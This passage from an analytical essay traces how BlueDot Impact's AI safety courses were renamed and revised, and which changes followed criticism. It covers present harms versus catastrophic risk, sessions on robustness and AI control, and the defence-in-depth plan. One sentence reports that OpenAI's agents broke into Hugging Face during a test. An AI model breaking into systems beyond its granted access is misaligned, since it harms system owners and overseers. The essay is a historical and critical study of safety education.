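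Ngo, who compiled the original curriculum, was one of the 17, and he shared some of the critics' unease about how the field grows. He thought the movement was too inclined to seek power, and his examples included recruiting high school students and favouring job and grant applicants who were worried about AI risk.

The nine complaints about theory give BlueDot some support for dropping agent foundations, but most were about arguments for AI risk in the style of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and only four people extended the complaint to research. Evan Hubinger, who had led one of the two groups in Ngo's pilot, defended MIRI's older theoretical work, arguing that there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on. By the time of his interview he thought the best work was all empirical.

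The interviews are dated. Ngo told McLean that models could solve a five-minute maths puzzle but were nowhere near writing a maths textbook. Turner made his point about helpful chatbots more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Some of the 17 have probably changed their minds since, perhaps in different directions. The interviews are better evidence about the courses of that time than about current ones. In early 2023, BlueDot's units on risk led towards misaligned AI, while people in the field were also worried about inequality, misuse and failing institutions. The current *AGI Strategy*, with its options on power concentration and gradual disempowerment, fits the range of answers better.

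### What the name "AI safety" covers

If researchers can't agree on what AI safety includes, a course that uses the name has to choose a meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field as all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. To describe how the term is usually used, they borrow a distinction from philosophy between a group's manifest concept, which is the definition its members think they are using, and its operative concept, which is the one that fits how they apply the word. Many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

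In November 2025 the front page of AI Safety Fundamentals still defined AI safety broadly, as work to "prevent harms caused by AI systems", and listed ethics beside alignment and governance among the challenges. But a few lines later it said that the current courses "primarily focus" on helping people prevent catastrophic risks from future systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the broad definition to guide practice as well. First, they argue that it better explains what the research has in common. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, that both were in its training text, and putting the two in different fields hides this common cause. Second, they argue that the narrow definition selects for researchers with certain beliefs. If two teams run similar experiments on a current model, and only one adds that the result will matter for more powerful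 systems, then only that team has done safety research under the narrow definition. The people who add such a sentence are mostly those who already believe it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a field that admits work on these terms will prevent less harm.

Proponents of the broad definition acknowledge the worry that it would draw attention away from catastrophic risk. They reply that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority and would have to compete with other work on how much harm it could prevent. They suspect it would not come out ahead. Jones has, in effect, already argued that it would, by giving his reasons for BlueDot's focus on catastrophe. If those reasons hold, BlueDot could accept the broad definition in full and keep its syllabus.

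The definition also would not bring all of AI ethics into a course. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much work on power and legitimacy, because its questions are not naturally about reducing harm. They also leave out work on transparency that values openness for its own sake.

The best defence of the courses is that a specialised course needn't represent a whole field. A course on heart surgery can reasonably omit skin disease, though people would object if it were called "Medicine". This defence holds when the title and the first page both state the restriction. The first page isn't enough by itself, because people also see the title on certificates, CVs and campus posters, which don't explain the course's scope.

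By this standard, "AGI Safety Fundamentals" was a better name than the one that replaced it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to the older name too. They read "AGI safety", Ngo's phrase in an earlier essay, as another name for AI safety as a whole, and they reject a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called. But their objection is to how researchers organise themselves, and someone choosing a course mainly needs to know what it will cover. Changing "AGI" to "AI" made the title much broader, but the courses still concentrated on advanced AI.

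BlueDot's October 2024 *AI Alignment Course* met both parts of the standard, with a specific title and a page that stated the course's limits. *AGI Strategy* also has a title that narrows the subject. *Technical AI Safety* is harder to defend, because BlueDot calls its courses the main entry point into the field and so can't as easily say that it teaches only a specialism. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society* has the least accurate title, because little of its textbook is about present harms.

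The problem is worse for copies of the courses. Members of the MIT reading group that kept the old name may never see the original courses' front page, which described their focus. A subtitle such as "risks from advanced AI" would tell them the focus without taking up reading time.

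## Which changes to the courses followed from criticism

BlueDot has renamed, reordered and replaced its courses several times since 2021, and critics could claim credit for any revision that looks like a concession. A revision should be credited to criticism only if it came after the criticism, the designers cited the criticism as a reason, and the content changed in the way the critics wanted. Ngo's 2022 rewording of the passage on deception meets all three conditions, because he made it in reply to the participant who had objected.

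These tests will miss cases where a designer changed a course because of criticism but didn't say so. That risk seems fairly small for the 2024 alignment courses, because Jones reviewed each round in public and credited feedback for even minor changes. After the March round, he reported that 2% of survey responses included complaints about moving to a new group for the project phase, and he promised to stop the practice. Another 3% included complaints about the workload and the reading times, and he cut core readings from the heaviest sessions. He would probably also have said so if a published critique had changed the syllabus.

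He also openly declined to reduce the emphasis on careers, which a few people had objected to. He answered that learning about careers counts as education, and that the course page had made the purpose clear to applicants. BlueDot's later starting course moved further from what these critics wanted by spending even more time on next steps.

### Two changes of name

In late 2022 the organisers still called their website AGI Safety Fundamentals. By 7 September 2023, when the podcaster Soroush Pour interviewed BlueDot's co-founder Jamie Bernardi, the courses were called AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot doesn't seem to have published a reason for the change.

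The course does not seem to have dropped "AGI" from its title in response to early critics. Some people had objected that the course would draw attention to AGI and inspire more people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. One of the organisers later described how the team had dealt with this objection, but did not mention the name change. The organiser wrote that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT came out the news was full of AGI anyway. The new name also did not address the complaint that the course neglected AI ethics.

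BlueDot Impact later dropped the second name too. It announced, probably in the first half of 2025, that it was moving its AI safety and biosecurity courses from separate websites to a single one under its own name. It wanted to make the courses easier to find, save engineering effort and give them a clearer common identity. The second name was broader than the courses, so a critic of it would have welcomed the change, but none of BlueDot's stated reasons concerned scope.

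### What participants' feedback changed in 2024

BlueDot Impact added a session on robustness, unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model) and control to its June 2024 alignment course. It explained that AI control had fitted badly in the governance week, that participants had shown interest in the other two topics, and that most of its courses had eight sessions while this one had seven. The team had reached many of these conclusions in its own review, but said participants' feedback "got it over the line".

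The new session passes the three tests, although feedback was only part of the cause. It partly answers the complaint about too few research approaches, and brings the syllabus a little closer to the published literature, where work on robustness is common. It doesn't answer the theorists' criticism. After that round, one facilitator made a similar point to BlueDot, saying that the techniques on the course don't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. BlueDot also justified the new topics as ways to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so the session added remedies without changing what the course presents as the main danger.

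Jones thought the extra week had probably lowered attendance. Participants saw control as the less relevant part of the session, and he considered dropping it. BlueDot evidently decided otherwise, since AI control is now one of the five areas in *Technical AI Safety*.

The revision of session 2, on what alignment is, is more clearly linked to criticism of the framing, though the people who study present harms would not have liked the direction. The session had the lowest-rated readings, and Jones blamed it in particular for the unclear focus on catastrophe that facilitators had complained about. He planned significant changes for the October round. During the June course he had tried to steer participants' projects towards the risks BlueDot cared about, but he didn't think that had been enough.

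BlueDot couldn't satisfy both the interviewees who wanted less on near-term risks and those who wanted less on long-term ones. In its reviews, it judges readings by their ratings only on the assumption that the course still meets its learning objectives, so it could more easily act on complaints that the objectives were unclear than on complaints that they were wrong. Jones says BlueDot needed to change some objectives in response to feedback, but the change he describes for session 2 sharpens the focus on catastrophe.

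Other feedback led to no particular change. Jones recorded the complaint about US-centred governance discussions without saying what he would do about it. When the Nigerian microbiologist later made a related point about *AGI Strategy*, someone who labels Korean data for safety tests agreed, and added that test writers elsewhere assume their criteria work in every language, an assumption that fails even in Korean.

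The discussion prompts changed too. Jones found that asking people how they could improve a proposal was more productive than asking only why it might fail, or whether it was useful at all. He may be right that this improves discussion. But a group improving a proposal has already accepted that it is worth improving, so facilitators who follow his advice closely could leave less room to question contested premises.

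BlueDot Impact also began writing more of the readings itself. In its appeal to funders for 2024 to 2026, it said that academia doesn't reward clear explanation and that nobody had presented many of the arguments in an accessible way. The new readings respond to participants who found the papers too hard. But students now learn more of the subject in BlueDot's own words, so it is more important that BlueDot points out what other people dispute.

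### The answer on present harms

In BlueDot's own essay of 4 December 2024, Jones explains why present harms are not the primary focus of the courses. He doesn't name any critic or say what prompted the essay. The essay came five weeks after he admitted in his review that the course was unclear about its focus, and in it he tells participants directly why they are taking the course. The facilitators' warning is therefore the most likely cause. The critics may also have contributed, since Jones had probably heard the objection he was answering.

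The essay gave people who wanted a session on discrimination or surveillance an explanation instead of a session. It was an improvement for people who think the courses hide their priorities, because students could now read the reasons for those priorities and argue with them.

BlueDot made its website clearer in the same year, but mostly to attract more applicants and tidy the site. Jones lists "clarifying the focus of the course" among changes to landing pages that weren't turning enough visitors into applicants. The site's "What is AI Safety?" section had contained only a sentence about new technologies bringing opportunities and novel risks. BlueDot Impact's *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* notes that this didn't answer the question, and describes the replacement as part of a general clean-up that also removed broken links.

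### The 2025 plan

In 2025 BlueDot Impact announced a much bigger revision, a set of courses built around defence in depth. The idea comes from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers stack several independent safeguards so that the others still work when one fails. BlueDot proposed five layers for AI:

- prevent anyone from training unacceptably dangerous models, for example through treaties and control of computing power
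- detect dangerous capabilities with evaluations and interpretability research
- constrain what dangerous models can do
- withstand attacks and accidents, through better biosecurity and cybersecurity
- adapt society to AGI, for example by reforming economic policy

The word "independent" is important. Suppose each layer stops 70% of the dangers that reach it. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through all five is

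0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24%

If one weakness defeats every layer at once, 30% gets through. A government that doesn't believe in the danger might neglect several layers together, so the real figure would be between the two.

BlueDot said the plan followed OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, whose test scores surprised even experts. BlueDot then reviewed its courses and decided they "weren't comprehensive enough for what's coming". It interviewed more than 50 experts and read published work on AI safety strategy.

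None of these reasons is an objection to the framing. The remark about comprehensiveness comes closest, but BlueDot was measuring the courses against the speed of AI progress. BlueDot asked 50 experts from "across the AI safety community" how soon AI would pose major risks, what it would cost to keep such systems under control, how fast dangerous capabilities would spread, whether AI would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The experts disagreed widely about remedies, which ranged from centralised government control of AI training to decentralised training combined with a more resilient society. Still, none of the questions was about harm that AI does now, and the experts can't be counted as 50 independent checks because they all came from one community.

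BlueDot Impact's planning notes, *How to construct a good AI safety plan*, narrow the subject at the start by proposing to take risks from an MIT database and focus first on the most pressing ones related to transformative AI, such as catastrophic misuse and misalignment. But they treat several disputed matters as unknowns. They ask planners to write scenarios for different arrival dates, speeds of progress and levels of difficulty in aligning AI. The published plan is firmer. It says people will disagree fiercely about what counts as dangerous, but that they should debate "how thick" each layer is, not whether society needs the layers at all.

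Some critics think technical work isn't enough, and parts of the plan move in their direction. It calls for treaty negotiators, economists and philosophers as well as machine learning researchers. O3 can't fully explain this, because about two weeks before OpenAI announced the model, Jones's essay had already suggested that BlueDot might need a course on "AI resilience", to prepare the rest of society for AI's effects.

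BlueDot Impact then delivered less than it had planned. In April 2026 the defence unit of its *AGI Strategy* course had sessions on preventing, constraining and withstanding, but none named after detecting or adapting. The adapting layer covered economic policy, so it was the easiest place to discuss jobs or inequality. The plan also included a "Defensive Engineering" course for people who build infrastructure, but BlueDot's July 2026 course list doesn't have one.

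### How "AGI" came back

In December 2024, Jones wrote that BlueDot Impact usually avoided the term AGI for two reasons. The term caused unproductive arguments, and BlueDot cared more about how AI would affect the world than about how general or capable a system was for its own sake. BlueDot followed this practice around that time when it advertised a short starter course as an introduction to transformative AI.

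Less than a year later the main starting course was called *AGI Strategy*. The 2025 plan introduces the name and BlueDot Impact's course page uses "AGI" freely, but neither explains the choice. The name was probably chosen to suit the audience, since the plan describes the course as one for leaders and entrepreneurs, and the AI companies they read about use the term. This is a guess, and BlueDot may instead have decided that the old arguments had died down.

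The change gave critics a more accurate label but put a contested premise back in the title. If Jones was right about the unproductive arguments, some sceptics will now have those arguments before applying.

### Revisions in 2026

BlueDot Impact changed its *AGI Strategy* course again between April and September 2026. By September the unit on harms listed sessions on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and no longer offered a choice of four dangers. The unit "Defence in Depth" had become "Strategies for the AGI Transition", so within about a year the idea behind the 2025 plan no longer appeared in the headings.

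The new strategy unit ends with two sessions called "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation". On paper, these are the closest BlueDot has come to meeting the demands of critics who say the courses treat their premises as settled, since they set aside time for disagreement and have participants reach their own verdict. Nothing BlueDot has published links the sessions to those critics, and they might equally come from participants' feedback or from a designer who thought the unit needed a better ending. Another title changed slightly in the opposite direction. The April session "Will AI progress accelerate even faster?" was apparently replaced by "How could progress accelerate from here?", which leaves less room to answer that it won't.

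BlueDot doesn't seem to have replied directly to the framing debate in 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists its posts up to early June, which cover who should take which course, grants, founders, and what more than ten AI safety organisations look for when hiring. None of the titles suggests an answer to critics. The list also includes what appear to be participants' projects on multilingual safety training and on monitoring a model in Indonesian. These relate to the complaint about which countries the course designers had in mind, but participants chose these projects themselves rather than taking them from the syllabus.

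The courses have kept their focus on catastrophic risk through every revision. When BlueDot merged its websites, it described its programmes as addressing catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. Two months after launching *AGI Strategy* alongside a $1 million fund, BlueDot Impact wrote that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, and that the number had to reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". By then it was recruiting company founders to the course, including 15 who had each raised at least $1 million. The mission in its *About us* is now to "build the workforce that protects humanity". An organisation with that aim will more readily treat a missing skill as a gap in the course than a missing harm.

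### Changes in other courses

Evidence about other courses is thinner. By May 2023, a Stanford group had reportedly added counter-arguments to its course. This would be the clearest case of a student group making a change that critics wanted, but the report is hearsay.

More often, groups copy BlueDot's revisions. The eight-week reading group described in *AI, AGI, AI Safety* follows nearly the same order as BlueDot's 2024 course, including a week on robustness and unlearning. Feedback from BlueDot's participants therefore probably affected what the reading group studied.

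Some edits changed only a title. MIT AI Alignment called an early week "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" in spring 2026 and "Trends & Timelines" by summer. The week's description, which includes forecasts "toward AGI", stayed the same, and the group gave no reason for the new title.

Not all newer courses are broader. One recent introduction to AI risk is built around a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A participant praised how carefully the course was designed for learning. In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* announced a free introductory AI safety course on Coursera, but didn't present it as a response to critics.

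### The record

The last column judges how well the evidence connects each change with criticism, whichever direction the criticism came from.

| Change | Date | Stated reason | Objection it answers | Link to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on "deception" | 2022 | A participant's objection | Disputed claims taught as settled | Strong |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals becomes AI Safety Fundamentals | Between late 2022 and September 2023 | None found | None | None shown |
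| Session on robustness, unlearning and control | June 2024 | Missing topics, participants' feedback, a standard course length | Too few research approaches | Fairly strong, but feedback was one cause among several |
| Revision of the session on what alignment is | Planned for October 2024 | Weak session, and facilitators found the focus on catastrophe unclear | Unclear focus; runs against the call for more on present harms | Strong |
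| Essay explaining why present harms are not central | December 2024 | None given for writing it | Neglect of present harms, answered with reasons and no new content | Plausible |
| AI Safety Fundamentals site merged into BlueDot's | Probably early 2025 | Navigation, engineering effort, clearer identity | An overly broad title, by accident | None shown |
| Courses built on defence in depth | 2025 | Progress after o3, more than 50 interviews, courses not comprehensive enough | Too much reliance on technical work, in part | Weak |
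| "AGI" returns in *AGI Strategy* | 2025 | None found | An overly broad title, by accident | None shown |
| "Examining the objections" added | Between April and September 2026 | None found | Disputed claims taught as settled | Possible |
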